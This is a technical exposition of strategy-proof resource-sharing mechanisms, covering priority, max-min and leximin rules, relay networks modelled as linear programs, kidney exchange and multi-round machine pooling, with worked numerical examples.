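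The same proof works when contributions are lists of numbers, as long as the two conditions hold for cuts in the direction from the honest report to the false one. The argument then applies to the position on the straight line between the two reports.

### When utility jumps

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a computer, agent 1 has priority, and both outside options are zero. Agent 2 brings $s$ units of memory. If agent 1 runs a small job, it gets utility 1 and agent 2 can have any utility up to $s$. Agent 1 can instead run a large job, worth 2, if there is at least one unit of memory. The large job occupies the whole computer and leaves agent 2 with nothing.

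If agent 2 reports one unit, agent 1 runs the large job and agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 2 reports 0.9 units, the large job is impossible, so agent 1 runs the small one and agent 2 gets 0.9.

The environment is resource-monotone because more memory never removes an outcome, and the utility functions are also monotone. When agent 2 reports less than one unit, it can absorb a small cut by accepting that much less. The condition does not apply when it reports more, because it then has only its outside option. Only continuity fails, because agent 2's utility jumps from nearly 1 to 0 as its report reaches one unit.

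Because of jumps, an agent can also gain by hiding when it has more than its outside option. Suppose the large job needs strictly more than one unit of memory and leaves agent 2 with a utility of 0.5. The table lists the utilities of agents 1 and 2 in both versions.

| Memory reported | Large job needs at least 1 unit | Large job needs more than 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
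| 0.9 | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 1.1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0.5 |

In the second version, an agent with 1.1 units doubles its utility by hiding 0.1. The utility functions are still monotone, because hiding less than 0.1 changes nothing. However close the honest report is to the threshold, it stays above the threshold after a small enough cut. Without continuity, agent 2's utility can therefore jump at the threshold, even though a small enough cut from any report does not raise that utility.

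Some jumps give agents no reason to lie. Suppose agent 2 can run its own job if it reports more than one unit and can run nothing otherwise, while agent 1's utility is always 1. Agent 2's utility jumps from 0 to 1 as its report rises, so it never gains by hiding memory. The proof requires only that utility does not jump upwards as the report falls. Full continuity is stronger but may be easier to check.

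### When someone else bears the loss

In the next example, utility has no jumps, but the agent cannot absorb a cut alone. Agents 1 and 2 both want to use a link of capacity 1. Agent 2 can reach the link directly, but agent 1's traffic must pass through a relay that agent 2 owns and does not need. Each agent's utility is the flow it receives, and outside options are again zero.

If agent 1 has priority and agent 2 reports a relay capacity of $s \le 1$, agent 1 gets $s$ and agent 2 gets the remaining $1 - s$. Agent 2 therefore does best by closing the relay, which raises agent 2's flow from 0 to 1.

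| Relay capacity reported | Priority to agent 1 | Max-min mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

A larger relay only adds feasible flows, and agent 2's utility changes smoothly with its report. But if the relay's capacity drops from 0.5 to 0.4, agent 1 loses 0.1 units, and agent 2 cannot prevent this by giving up some of its own flow. The utility functions are therefore not monotone. If agent 2's true capacity is 1, an honest report leaves it with only its outside option, so the condition does not apply at that report. The condition fails at every report between 0 and 1, and agent 2 gains from each of them.

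The max-min mechanism is truthful here, as it was in the graphics memory example, because it lowers agent 2's flow to match agent 1's.

Reversing the order also makes the priority rule truthful. Agent 2 then takes the whole link whatever it reports, and the relay stays idle. The proof uses the condition only at the serial optimum, so an environment can meet it under one order and fail it under another.

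### Priority when goods must stay whole

With indivisible goods, agents usually cannot absorb small losses, and their utility changes in jumps. Priority rules can still be truthful if they never use the resources of an agent they fail to serve. *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences* studies agents who are satisfied if they receive one of the bundles they want and unsatisfied otherwise. An agent who doesn't get such a bundle keeps everything they brought.

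Under this requirement, a satisfied agent has no reason to lie. If an unsatisfied agent hides some of its items, the outcome the rule chose under honest reports is still feasible, because that outcome did not use the agent's items. It is therefore still the best outcome, as in the short proof for suppliers who hide capacity, and the agent remains unsatisfied. The paper also shows that no agent can gain by lying about its wishes.

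In the relay example, suppose the link can serve only one agent. The centre can then use the relay only if it gives agent 2 the link. So agent 2 gets the link even if agent 1 has priority, and agent 2 gains nothing by closing the relay.

The requirement excludes some outcomes that would otherwise be feasible. The paper proves that without it, no truthful rule is always Pareto efficient when at least three agents swap items one for one. In the example behind the proof, three agents own three items each, and each needs three items that it likes. Nine items cannot all change hands in pairs, so at least one agent goes unsatisfied. That agent can gain by pretending not to like one of the items, without lying about what it owns.

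*Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to patients who each bring up to two willing donors, none of whom can donate to their own patient. A donor gives a kidney to a stranger only if the donor's own patient receives one. The mechanism serves as many patients as possible and breaks ties by a fixed priority order. It does not use the donors of a patient it does not serve, so that patient cannot get a kidney by hiding one of them.

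Patients who do get a kidney may still want to hide a donor, because if one donor is enough to secure the kidney, the second can be spared an operation. Hidden resources are therefore valuable here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' model. Caragiannis and colleagues call a mechanism truthful only if any patient who would get a kidney by reporting two donors would lose it by hiding one. They prove that no deterministic mechanism that is truthful in this sense can guarantee more than half the largest possible number of transplants when a second donor can help at most one extra patient.

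A lottery avoids this limit. The mechanism cancels all exchanges with probability $k\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of donors by which the total falls short of two per patient and $\varepsilon$ is small. A patient who hides a donor and would still get a kidney therefore lowers their own chance of getting it by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the expected number of transplants approaches the maximum.

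### Lies by groups

Liu and colleagues claim that the max-min mechanism is group strategy-proof, but they do not claim this for the priority mechanism. Resource monotonicity and continuity do not prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together.

Suppose a third agent owns the relay and always gets exactly its outside option. The condition on small cuts does not apply to this agent, and its utility is constant and therefore continuous. If the contributions of agents 1 and 2 do not affect the outcome, the theorem applies and no agent can gain by acting alone.

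But if agent 3 closes the relay, agent 1 loses its flow and agent 2's flow rises from 0 to 1. Agent 2 gains and agent 3 doesn't lose, so they gain as a group under the stronger of the two standard definitions. If agent 2 can pay agent 3 outside the mechanism, both can gain.

### Serving the largest contributors first

A fixed order favours some agents regardless of what they contribute. A lottery could choose the order before anyone reports, and the mechanism would remain truthful if the conditions held under every order. Liu and colleagues instead let the order depend on the reports. Each agent $i$ has a public weight $l_i$, and the mechanism serves agents in decreasing order of $l_i s_i$, a property they call order envy-freeness. With equal weights, the largest contributor comes first.

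In the pool of 12 units, with outside options of 1 and equal weights, agent 3 comes first because it contributes 5 units. It gets 10 units and the others get 1 each. If agent 3 hides 2 units, the pool shrinks to 10 and agent 2 comes first instead, so agent 3 gets only 1. Under the max-min mechanism, an agent could often hide resources without losing anything, but here it can lose a lot by hiding them.

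The serial theorem does not apply directly to this mechanism, because an agent's utility can jump when its place in the order changes. Liu and colleagues state that a similar argument works but omit the details. One can compare the outcomes of honest and false reports in two steps.

First, agent $i$ lowers its report while the order stays the same as under honest reports. If the conditions of the serial theorem hold for this fixed order, agent $i$ cannot gain. In the example, the pool shrinks to 10 but agent 3 stays in front, so its share falls from 10 to 8.

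Second, the reports stay the same while agent $i$ moves back in the priority order to the position set by its lower report. The agents that were ahead of $i$ stay ahead in the same order and get the same utilities as before. Before the move, the mechanism chose the best outcome for $i$ among those that give these agents their utilities. After the move, it first maximizes the utilities of the agents that have moved ahead of $i$, so $i$ cannot do better than before. In the example, agent 3's share falls from 8 to 1.

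The first step requires continuity under each fixed order. Liu and colleagues' theorem on priority by contribution does not mention this condition but needs it. In the example with the large job, suppose agent 1 contributes 10 units of something that does not affect which jobs can run. Agent 1 then comes first whether agent 2 reports 1 unit of memory or 0.9, and agent 2 still gains by hiding 0.1 units.

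The second step requires that the order of the other agents stay the same when one agent lowers its report. Their order can change if some of them are tied, because Liu and colleagues allow any sorting algorithm. Selection sort, a common method, repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it with the first number in the unsorted part of the list. These swaps can change the order of equal numbers.

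Suppose agents 1 to 4 contribute 5, 5, 4 and 3.5 units. The centre uses selection sort, then reads the result from largest to smallest. Agent 3 considers reporting 3 units instead of 4.

| Agent 3's report | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

Now suppose the centre can set up a shared machine in only two ways, and the size of the contributions does not matter. One setup gives agent 1 a utility of 1, and the other gives agents 2 and 3 a utility of 1 each. All other utilities are 0. If agent 3 is honest, agent 1 comes first and agent 3 has a utility of 0. By reporting 3 units, agent 3 falls to last place but puts agent 2 first, which raises agent 3's utility to 1.

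A fixed rule for ties, such as serving the agent with the lower number first, prevents this. The order of any two agents then depends only on their own reports, so an agent that lowers its report can only move itself back.

Priority by contribution also makes exaggeration more tempting, because a false claim can move an agent to the front. Suppose two agents with 4 and 5 units of storage compete for a processor and need hardly any storage. The agent with 4 units can claim 6, get the processor and never have to provide the 2 extra units.

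The centre may therefore have to measure contributions instead of relying on reports. Ngan, Dingledine and Wallach propose this for Tor in *Building Incentives into Tor*. Tor is a network in which volunteers relay internet traffic to keep its users anonymous. In their design, Tor's central directory authorities measure how well the relays perform and publish a list of those whose own traffic should get priority.

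## Checking the conditions in a network of users who relay traffic

The two 2015 theorems apply only where their conditions hold, so a designer has to check the conditions for each application. Liu and colleagues check them for users who relay each other's downloads. They mention Xunyou, an online gaming platform that faces this problem when it tries to reduce congestion across several internet providers' networks. Three of the four conditions follow from short arguments about flows, but proving the fourth, continuity in the report, requires a result about linear programs.

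### Users, servers and private capacities

Each of $n$ users wants a file from one of several servers, and user $i$'s file has size $z_i$. The link between user $k$ and server $j$ has bandwidth $b_{k,j}$, and we write $b_i$ for the bandwidth of user $i$'s direct link to the server that holds its file. Users can also pass data to each other over links of unlimited bandwidth, though limits on these links would not change the results. All of this is public, and nobody earns anything from owning a link.

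A user's private contribution $s_i$ is the most data that can enter its machine per second, including data it relays. With a flow of $x_i$, its utility is minus its download time, $-z_i/x_i$. Its outside option, the utility of using only the direct link, is

$$r_i = -\frac{z_i}{b_i}.$$

Liu and colleagues instead write $r_i = b_i$, which is a bandwidth, not a delay. Taken literally, this would make every outcome worse than staying out, because all utilities are negative and $b_i$ is positive. The mistake does not affect their linear programs, which require $x_i \ge b_i$, or equivalently $u_i \ge -z_i/b_i$.

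They also allow any real number as a report. But if a user reports a capacity below $b_i$, the flow guaranteed by the mechanism exceeds that capacity, and no allocation meets all the requirements. Reports must therefore be at least $b_i$, and so must true capacities. A user with a slower machine could not fill its direct link even on its own, so its outside option would depend on private information, which the model rules out.

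### The linear program

Let $y_{i,k}$ be the part of user $i$'s file, per second, that leaves the server over user $k$'s link. Let $f_i^{\text{in}}(k)$ and $f_i^{\text{out}}(k)$ be the amounts of user $i$'s file that enter and leave user $k$'s machine over links between users. The centre looks for non-negative flows that satisfy these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x_i = \sum_k y_{i,k}$ | All of user $i$'s flow leaves the server over some user's link |
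| $x_i = y_{i,i} + f_i^{\text{in}}(i)$ | All of it arrives at user $i$ |
| $f_i^{\text{out}}(k) = y_{i,k} + f_i^{\text{in}}(k)$ for $k \ne i$ | Relays pass on exactly what they receive |
| $\sum_i y_{i,k} \le b_{k,j}$, over users $i$ with a file on server $j$ | No server link carries more than its bandwidth |
| $\sum_i \big(y_{i,k} + f_i^{\text{in}}(k)\big) \le s_k$ | No machine takes in more than its reported capacity |
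| $x_i \ge b_i$ | Nobody does worse than with the direct link |
| $x_i \ge z_i / D$ | Nobody waits longer than $D$ seconds |

The first three constraints together prevent a user from forwarding any of its own file. The private reports appear only on the right-hand side of the fifth constraint. The proofs use both facts.

With 100 users who are all linked to each other, the program has about a million variables, most of them for the 9,900 links. A centre can shrink the program by combining all files from the same server into one flow with several destinations, since it can always divide the combined flow into separate deliveries afterwards. With five servers, this reduces the number of variables for the links between users to 49,500.

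Liu and colleagues use a binary search to find the shortest possible maximum delay. The search starts with the range from zero to the longest delay that any user would have on its direct link. The centre tests the midpoint of the range and continues with the lower half if the constraints have a solution there, or the upper half if they do not. Because the search stops after finitely many steps, it may miss the exact optimum. With a starting range of 12 seconds, the error after 20 steps is at most about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

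The error gives users no reason to lie if the centre returns the shortest delay that passed the test. The range depends only on public information, so the possible answers are the same whatever users report. A larger report can make a failing test pass but never the reverse, so it cannot increase the returned delay.

The centre can also avoid the search by replacing $1/D$ with a variable $t$ and maximising $t$, as in the earlier program for the lowest flow. This single linear program gives the exact answer.

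Once the centre knows the shortest maximum delay $D^*$, it lowers each user's flow to

$$x_i = \max\!\Big(b_i,\ \frac{z_i}{D^*}\Big)$$

and solves one more linear program to find the routes. Everyone then waits exactly $D^*$ seconds, except users whose direct links are faster than that.

For the priority mechanism, the centre drops the constraint on delay and solves $n$ programs, one for each user in priority order. The guarantee $x_i \ge b_i$ applies to all users from the start, so users early in the order cannot leave anyone with less than the outside option.

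### Two users with numbers

Suppose users A and B in the 2014 example each want a file of 12 units. Their direct links have bandwidth 1, their links to each other's servers have bandwidth 4, and their machines have capacity 7. Without relaying, each waits 12 seconds.

Relayed data passes through two machines and direct data through only one, so it is best to fill the direct links first. B then relays $x_A - 1$ units to A, and A relays $x_B - 1$ units to B. A's machine takes in $x_A$ units for A and $x_B - 1$ units for B, which gives

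$$x_A + (x_B - 1) \le 7, \quad \text{or} \quad x_A + x_B \le 8.$$

The same inequality holds for B's machine. Each user can receive at most 5 units, 1 over the direct link and 4 through the other user.

The max-min mechanism gives both users 4 units and a delay of 3 seconds. The binary search tests delays of 6 seconds and then 3 seconds, and both are possible. It then tests 1.5 seconds, which fails because each user would need 8 units, and all later tests fail too. If A reports a capacity of 5, the inequality becomes $x_A + x_B \le 6$, and both users get 3 units and wait 4 seconds.

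| A's report | Max-min mechanism, A and B | Priority to B, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 2 and 5 |
| 7 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| 9 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 |

If B has priority, A receives only 1 unit for any report from 1 to 5, because B takes all the extra capacity. B reaches its maximum of 5 when A reports 5, so A keeps each additional unit it reports from 5 to 7. Beyond 7, B's machine is the bottleneck, and A's flow stays at 3. A's flow never falls as its report rises, so A has no reason to hide capacity under either mechanism.

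An honest user may gain nothing under max-min when files differ in size. Suppose A's file has 6 units and B's has 36. B can receive at most 5 units per second, so the maximum delay can be no shorter than 7.2 seconds. A needs only 0.83 units per second to finish by then, but the mechanism guarantees it 1 unit per second because of its direct link. A therefore relays 4 units per second for B but still waits 6 seconds, the same as it would on its own. A could have received 3 units per second without slowing B down.

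### Adding capacity and cancelling flows

The environment is resource-monotone because reporting a larger capacity only relaxes one upper limit. If a set of flows fits through a machine of capacity 5, it also fits through one of capacity 7, and the other constraints do not change.

It is also continuous, in the sense that the centre can lower one user's utility alone. Any flow that reaches user $i$ consists of paths from the server to $i$, apart from loops that deliver nothing. The centre can send less along these paths without increasing the load on any link or machine or changing the other users' flows. To give user $i$ a lower utility $v$, the centre reduces that user's flow to $-z_i/v$. As the flow approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, so the centre can reach every lower utility. The definition therefore holds literally here, unlike in the computing pools.

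Under the guarantee $x_i \ge b_i$, the centre never lowers a flow below $b_i$, and cancelling works the same way until the flow reaches $b_i$. The max-min mechanism is therefore truthful, even when users misreport as a group.

### A loss that a user can bear alone

The priority theorem requires that a user above its outside option can absorb a small cut in its own capacity. A user in this network can do so because everything it downloads passes through its own machine. If its capacity falls by $\varepsilon$, the centre can cancel $\varepsilon$ units of the user's own flow. The machine then takes in $\varepsilon$ units less, so the remaining traffic fits within the reduced capacity. Other users, including those whose data the machine relays, lose nothing.

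The user's delay rises by at most $\delta$ seconds if

$$\frac{z_i}{x_i - \varepsilon} - \frac{z_i}{x_i} \le \delta, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac{\delta x_i^2}{z_i + \delta x_i}.$$

When B has priority and both users report 7, A receives 3 units and waits 4 seconds. If A accepts one more second of waiting, it can lose up to 0.6 units. The largest loss the condition covers occurs at $\delta = 8$, where the formula gives $\varepsilon \le 2$. Losing 2 units would leave A with 1 unit and a wait of 12 seconds, the same as on its direct link.

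Liu and colleagues use a longer argument. They first prove that the centre can rearrange any solution so that each user fills its own direct link, and then they cancel flow on that link. If another user's data occupies the link, the two users exchange routes, and no machine carries more than before. The rearrangement is valid but unnecessary, since cancelling any part of the user's own flow is enough.

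The argument depends on one limit covering both downloading and relaying, but many internet connections have separate limits for downloads and uploads. Suppose A's private contribution is its upload capacity, which it needs only for relaying, while the download limits of 7 are public. B again has priority.

| Upload capacity A reports | Priority to B, A and B | Max-min mechanism, A and B |
|---|---|---|
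| 0 | 5 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 4 |

If A's true upload capacity is 4, it gains 2 units by reporting 2 or less, so the priority mechanism is no longer truthful, even though larger reports still only add feasible flows and A's flow has no jumps. When A's upload capacity falls from 4 to 3.9, B can no longer receive 5 units, and A cannot prevent this by downloading less. The same was true of the relay that its owner did not need. The max-min mechanism remains truthful.

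### Why flows do not jump

The priority theorem also requires each user's flow to change continuously with that user's report. According to *Parametric LP Analysis* (Holder, 2010), researchers have studied since the mid-1950s how the solutions of linear programs respond to changes in the data.

For the user at the front of the order, a short argument gives most of the proof of continuity. *Continuity in Parametric Linear Programming* (Lahiri, 2024) gives this argument for any linear program with a fixed objective and fixed coefficients. If we average the best flows for two different reports, the result satisfies the constraints for the average report, because all the constraints are linear. The maximum at the average report is therefore at least the average of the two maxima, so the maximum is a concave function of the report.

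A concave function on an interval can jump only at an endpoint, where it may drop suddenly. Once the centre has fixed B's flow at its maximum, any higher value for B would make the next program infeasible. That program is therefore at the edge of the range in which it has solutions, so concavity alone does not rule out a jump for the users later in the order.

Duality closes this gap. Adding up multiples of the constraints gives an upper limit on the quantity that a program maximises. If A reports $s$, where $s$ is at most 7, the machine's limit is $x_A + x_B \le s + 1$. Subtracting the guarantee $x_A \ge 1$ gives $x_B \le s$. The links give another limit, $x_B \le 5$. The multipliers that produce valid limits depend on the coefficients and the objective, but not on the right-hand side. *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*, a set of lecture notes, uses this to prove that finitely many such limits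 determine the optimum, which for a maximum is the smallest of them. Each limit is a linear function of the right-hand side, so their minimum is continuous wherever the program has a solution, including at the edge.

In the example, B's flow is $x_B = \min(5, s)$, which is piecewise linear and concave. Liu and colleagues call the first user's curve convex, citing a lemma from Adler and Monteiro's *A geometric view of parametric linear programming* (1992). That lemma concerns the minimum of a linear program, for which the curve is convex.

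An induction then covers the rest of the order. In the second program, the right-hand side contains A's report and also the value at which the centre has fixed B's flow. A's largest flow is

$$x_A = \min\big(5,\ s + 1 - x_B,\ 8 - x_B\big),$$

which is continuous in $s$ and $x_B$ together. Since $x_B$ is itself a continuous function of $s$, so is A's flow. The same step works for a third user, whose program contains two fixed flows, and for everyone after that. Liu and colleagues base it on *Multiparametric Linear Programming* (Gal and Nedoma, 1972), which treats programs whose right-hand sides depend on several parameters at once.

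Substituting $x_B = \min(5, s)$ yields the flows in the table above:

$$x_A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 \le s \le 5, \\ s - 4 & \text{if } 5 \le s \le 7, \\ 3 & \text{if } s \ge 7. \end{cases}$$

This curve is continuous but not concave, because it is flat at first and then rises. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) covers the general problem of optimising one variable among all the optimal solutions of a linear program, as the centre does for the second user. The optimal value of that variable changes continuously with the right-hand side of the constraints. For a maximum, it is also concave on every interval where the optimal value of the program's original objective is linear. Here B's flow changes slope at $s = 5$, and A's flow is concave on each side of that point.

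The routes themselves may change abruptly. In a small example from Holder, the optimal value falls linearly until a parameter reaches 3, even though a different set of variables determines the solution once the parameter passes 2. A lie can therefore change the routes completely without causing a jump in anyone's flow, which is why the proof is based on utilities rather than routes. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*, the number of bends in the curve can also grow exponentially with the size of the program. These bends add no computation for the centre, because it solves the programs only for the reports it receives.

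The result covers private numbers on the right-hand side of a constraint, but not those that multiply a flow. Istace and colleagues give a minimal example that maximises $x$ subject to $x \le 5$ and $\lambda x \ge 0$. The optimum is 0 for every negative $\lambda$ and jumps to 5 when $\lambda$ reaches zero. If users privately knew what share of the relayed data their machines lose, that share would multiply flows in the constraints, and a designer would have to prove continuity separately.

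### Priority by contribution, and groups

These arguments don't depend on who comes first, so the conditions hold under every fixed order. The centre can therefore serve the largest contributors first, as long as it breaks ties by a fixed rule. Suppose A's machine has capacity 8 and B's has 7. If both report honestly, A comes first and receives 5 units, while B receives 3. If A instead reports 6, B comes first and receives 5, while A receives 2.

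Groups can still manipulate the priority mechanism in a network that meets every condition. Suppose users 1 and 2 want files from server S, and users 3 and 4 want files from server T. All four have direct links of bandwidth 1 and machines of capacity 4, and user 4 also has a link of bandwidth 3 to server S. User 4 can pass data to users 2 and 3, and user 3 can pass data to user 1. There are no other links.

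If user 1 has priority, it receives 4 units, 3 of them through users 4 and 3, and every other user receives 1. If user 3 reports a capacity of 1, it can no longer relay anything, so the 3 units go to user 2 instead. User 2 gains and user 3 still receives 1 unit, so the two gain as a group under the stronger of the two standard definitions.

The max-min mechanism prevents this, but it can waste a lot of bandwidth. Users 3 and 4 can never receive more than 1 unit each, so if all files have the same size, the mechanism gives everyone 1 unit and leaves the link of bandwidth 3 idle.

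### When each user must use a single route

This assumes that a file can travel over several routes at once. Liu and colleagues proved that the single-route version is NP-complete by a reduction from the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum.

Suppose several users want files from one server, their direct links are slow, and there are two relays, each with a link to the server that can carry half of the combined file sizes per second. If each user can use only one route, all of them can finish within one second only if they split into two groups whose files have the same total size. Files of 3, 5, 6 and 8 units allow this, because 3 and 8 make 11, as do 5 and 6. Three files of 4 units can't be split this way, but if users could use several routes, two of them could take one relay each and the third could fetch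 2 units through each relay.

If every user has a direct link, some single-route allocation always exists, so the hard part is finding one that meets a target such as a common delay. Liu and colleagues show that the problem with several routes is at least as hard as the standard multicommodity flow problem with divisible flows. In 2014 they knew of no better method for that problem than linear programming.

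Three of the four conditions still hold when each user's traffic is restricted to a single route. Reporting more capacity still only adds feasible flows, the centre can still send less along a user's route, and users can still absorb small cuts by downloading less. The max-min mechanism therefore remains truthful if the centre finds the exact optimum, which may take a very long time in large networks. An approximate method may not be truthful, because it might happen to find a better outcome for a smaller report, and a user could then gain by hiding capacity.

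Continuity in the report is the condition that fails, and the priority mechanism fails with it. Suppose A and B must each choose between the direct link and the route through the other user, and B again has priority.

| A's report | Several routes, A and B | Single route, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 + 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
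| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 4 |

If B can use several routes at once, it keeps its direct link and gradually adds traffic relayed through A. When A reports 3, for example, B receives 2 units through A and 1 over its direct link. If B can use only one route, it has to give up the direct link to use the relay, so it benefits only if the relay can deliver more than 1 unit.

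As long as A reports at most 2, B stays on its direct link and uses none of A's capacity, so A can use all of it for its own file. As soon as A reports more than 2, B switches to the relay and takes all of A's capacity except the 1 unit that the mechanism guarantees A, so A's flow drops from 2 to 1. If A's true capacity is 4, A therefore doubles its flow by reporting 2, and it gains from the same lie whenever its true capacity is strictly between 2 and 6.

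## Leximin as a less wasteful truthful rule, 2015 to 2022

Liu and colleagues left open whether a truthful mechanism can reach the max-min value without lowering every agent's utility to it. Leximin is an obvious candidate, because it reaches the same lowest utility and then raises the other agents' utilities as far as it can. In the pool of 12 units, where agent 1 can use only 2, leximin gives the three agents 2, 5 and 5 units, while the 2015 mechanism gives them 2 each. If agent 2 hides 3 units, leximin gives them 2, 3.5 and 3.5, so agent 2 loses by hiding units.

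Leximin does not always discourage hiding, though. In the graphics memory example, it gives agent 2 all the hours that agent 1 cannot use, so agent 2 does best by reporting no memory. Whether leximin answers the open question therefore depends on the environment. Most proofs that leximin is truthful concern private preferences, but several mix a little of one outcome into another, a technique that also works for private contributions.

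### Classrooms and four requirements

A large Californian school district wanted a fair way to assign unused classrooms in public schools to charter schools. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah designed a lottery for it in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*. Each charter school reports how many classrooms it needs and which buildings it would accept. Its utility is 1 if it gets all the classrooms it needs in one acceptable building, and 0 otherwise. The lottery applies leximin to the charter schools' chances of getting a utility of 1.

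Suppose building $a$ has one free classroom and building $b$ has two. Schools 1, 2 and 3 need one classroom each, and school 4 needs two. School 1 accepts only $a$, school 2 accepts both buildings, and schools 3 and 4 accept only $b$. Schools 3 and 4 cannot both fit into $b$, so each gets a 1/2 chance of a place. When school 3 is chosen, $b$ still has room for school 2, and school 1 can use $a$. When school 4 is chosen, only one of schools 1 and 2 can be placed, in $a$, so each of them has an overall chance of 3/4.

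A rule that fills as many classrooms as possible would reward lies. If a building has four classrooms and two schools need 3 and 2, the school that needs 3 gets the space. The other school can claim to need 4 and get it instead. Under leximin, no group of schools can lie in a way that benefits every member. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that leximin's lottery fills, on average, at least a quarter of the largest possible number of classrooms. In experiments based on the district's data, the average was at least 98% of that maximum.

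The same results hold in any setting that meets four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Used to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | For any two feasible allocations, some feasible allocation gives every agent the same weighted average of its two utilities | No envy, group strategy-proofness |
| Equality | All agents have the same highest possible utility | Each of $n$ agents gets at least $1/n$ of that utility |
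| Shifting allocations | The centre can give one agent's share to another without affecting the rest | No envy |
| Optimal utilisation | No other preferences would make an agent's share worth more than it is to that agent | No envy, group strategy-proofness |

Convexity matters because it lets the centre make small improvements. Suppose that, compared with a leximin allocation, another allocation would help one of the agents at or below some utility level and hurt none of them. The centre could then mix a little of that allocation into the leximin one. Agents above the level might lose, but too little to fall to it, so the mixture would be better under leximin. That is impossible, so no such allocation exists. Kurokawa and colleagues use a similar argument to show that each agent gets the same utility in every leximin allocation, so it does not matter how the centre breaks ties.

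If a group lies about its preferences and every member gains, Kurokawa and colleagues show that some honest agent loses and ends up worse off than all the liars. By optimal utilisation, each liar's share is worth at least as much under its false preferences as under its true ones. Any agent whose share is worth no more than the losing agent's under the reported preferences is therefore honest too. Returning to the original allocation would help the losing agent and hurt nobody at or below its level, which is impossible if the new allocation is leximin.

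The last step requires the original allocation to remain feasible after the lie. It remains feasible when agents misreport preferences, but hiding resources can make it infeasible. Dominant resource fairness meets all four requirements, yet in the earlier computing example an agent completed more jobs by hiding memory.

### Sharing machines over several rounds

Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2022), in *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds*, studied agents that pool identical machines. Each agent owns a known share of the pool, its endowment, and reports in advance how many machines it needs in each round. Its utility is the total number of machines it receives over all rounds, not counting any beyond its demand in a given round. The mechanism divides each agent's utility by its endowment and applies leximin to the results.

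Suppose three agents each contribute one machine per round for three rounds. Agent 1 needs 3 machines in the first round and none afterwards, while the others need 2 in every round. Leximin gives agent 1 all 3 machines in the first round and lets the others share them in the next two, so each agent gets 3 in total. Li and colleagues note that several existing mechanisms, which learn the demands only as each round begins, would give agent 1 a utility of 1.

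An algorithm like Megiddo's computes the allocation, with the agents as suppliers and the rounds as demanders. Agent $a$'s cap is $\lambda \alpha_a$, where $\alpha_a$ is its endowment, and the link between an agent and a round carries at most the agent's demand in that round. The algorithm can therefore fix an agent's total once the agent has all it wants from the rounds that still have machines, even though other agents can still receive those machines.

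The rule wastes nothing, and no agent loses when the supply in any round grows. No group can misreport its demands in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off.

Endowments are public in this model, but the results of Li and colleagues imply that an agent cannot gain by hiding machines if hidden machines are worthless. Reporting fewer machines reduces the supply, which cannot help the agent, and lowers the agent's endowment in the leximin comparison. Li and colleagues prove that nobody else loses when one agent's endowment falls and the supply stays the same. Total utility does not change, because the rule still uses every machine that someone wants, so the agent whose endowment fell cannot gain.

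### Half the value of staying out

In practice, owners can often run their own jobs on machines they hide. Li and colleagues therefore compare each agent's utility with the utility it could get by using its own share of every round, and prove that leximin guarantees at least half of that.

When the algorithm fixes agent $a$'s total, $a$ gets its full demand in every round that still has machines left. Its total is also at least its proportional share of the exhausted rounds, because the agents that use up those rounds receive no more than $a$ per unit of endowment. On its own, $a$ could get at most the sum of that demand and that share. Its total is at least the larger of the two, and therefore at least half of what it could get on its own.

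No max-min rule can guarantee agents more than half of what they would get by keeping their own machines. Suppose ten agents each own one machine and share all 10 in each of two rounds. Agent 1 needs one machine per round, and the others each need two in the first round and none in the second. The agents can use at most 11 machines over the two rounds, so a max-min rule gives each of them 1.1. Agent 1 would have received 2 by keeping its own machine in both rounds. With $n$ agents and $n$ machines per round, agent 1 gets $1 + 1/n$, which approaches half of 2 as $n$ grows.

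A designer could require every agent to do at least as well as on its own and maximise the lowest utility among the remaining outcomes. But Li and colleagues show that no such rule is truthful. Suppose three agents with equal endowments share 6 machines in each of two rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Utility from own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, true demand | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 1, false demand | 3 | 2 | 4 |
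| Agents 2 and 3, demand | 0 | 3 | 2 each |

If agent 1 is honest, every agent gets 3. If agent 1 claims to need 2 machines in the second round, the rule must give it a utility of 4, so it gets the extra machine it wants, and agents 2 and 3 drop to 2.5 each. Agent 1 can gain because its reported demand affects its own guarantee. In the relay network, a user's guarantee depends only on the public bandwidth of its direct link, so this kind of lie is impossible.

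### Donors as private contributions

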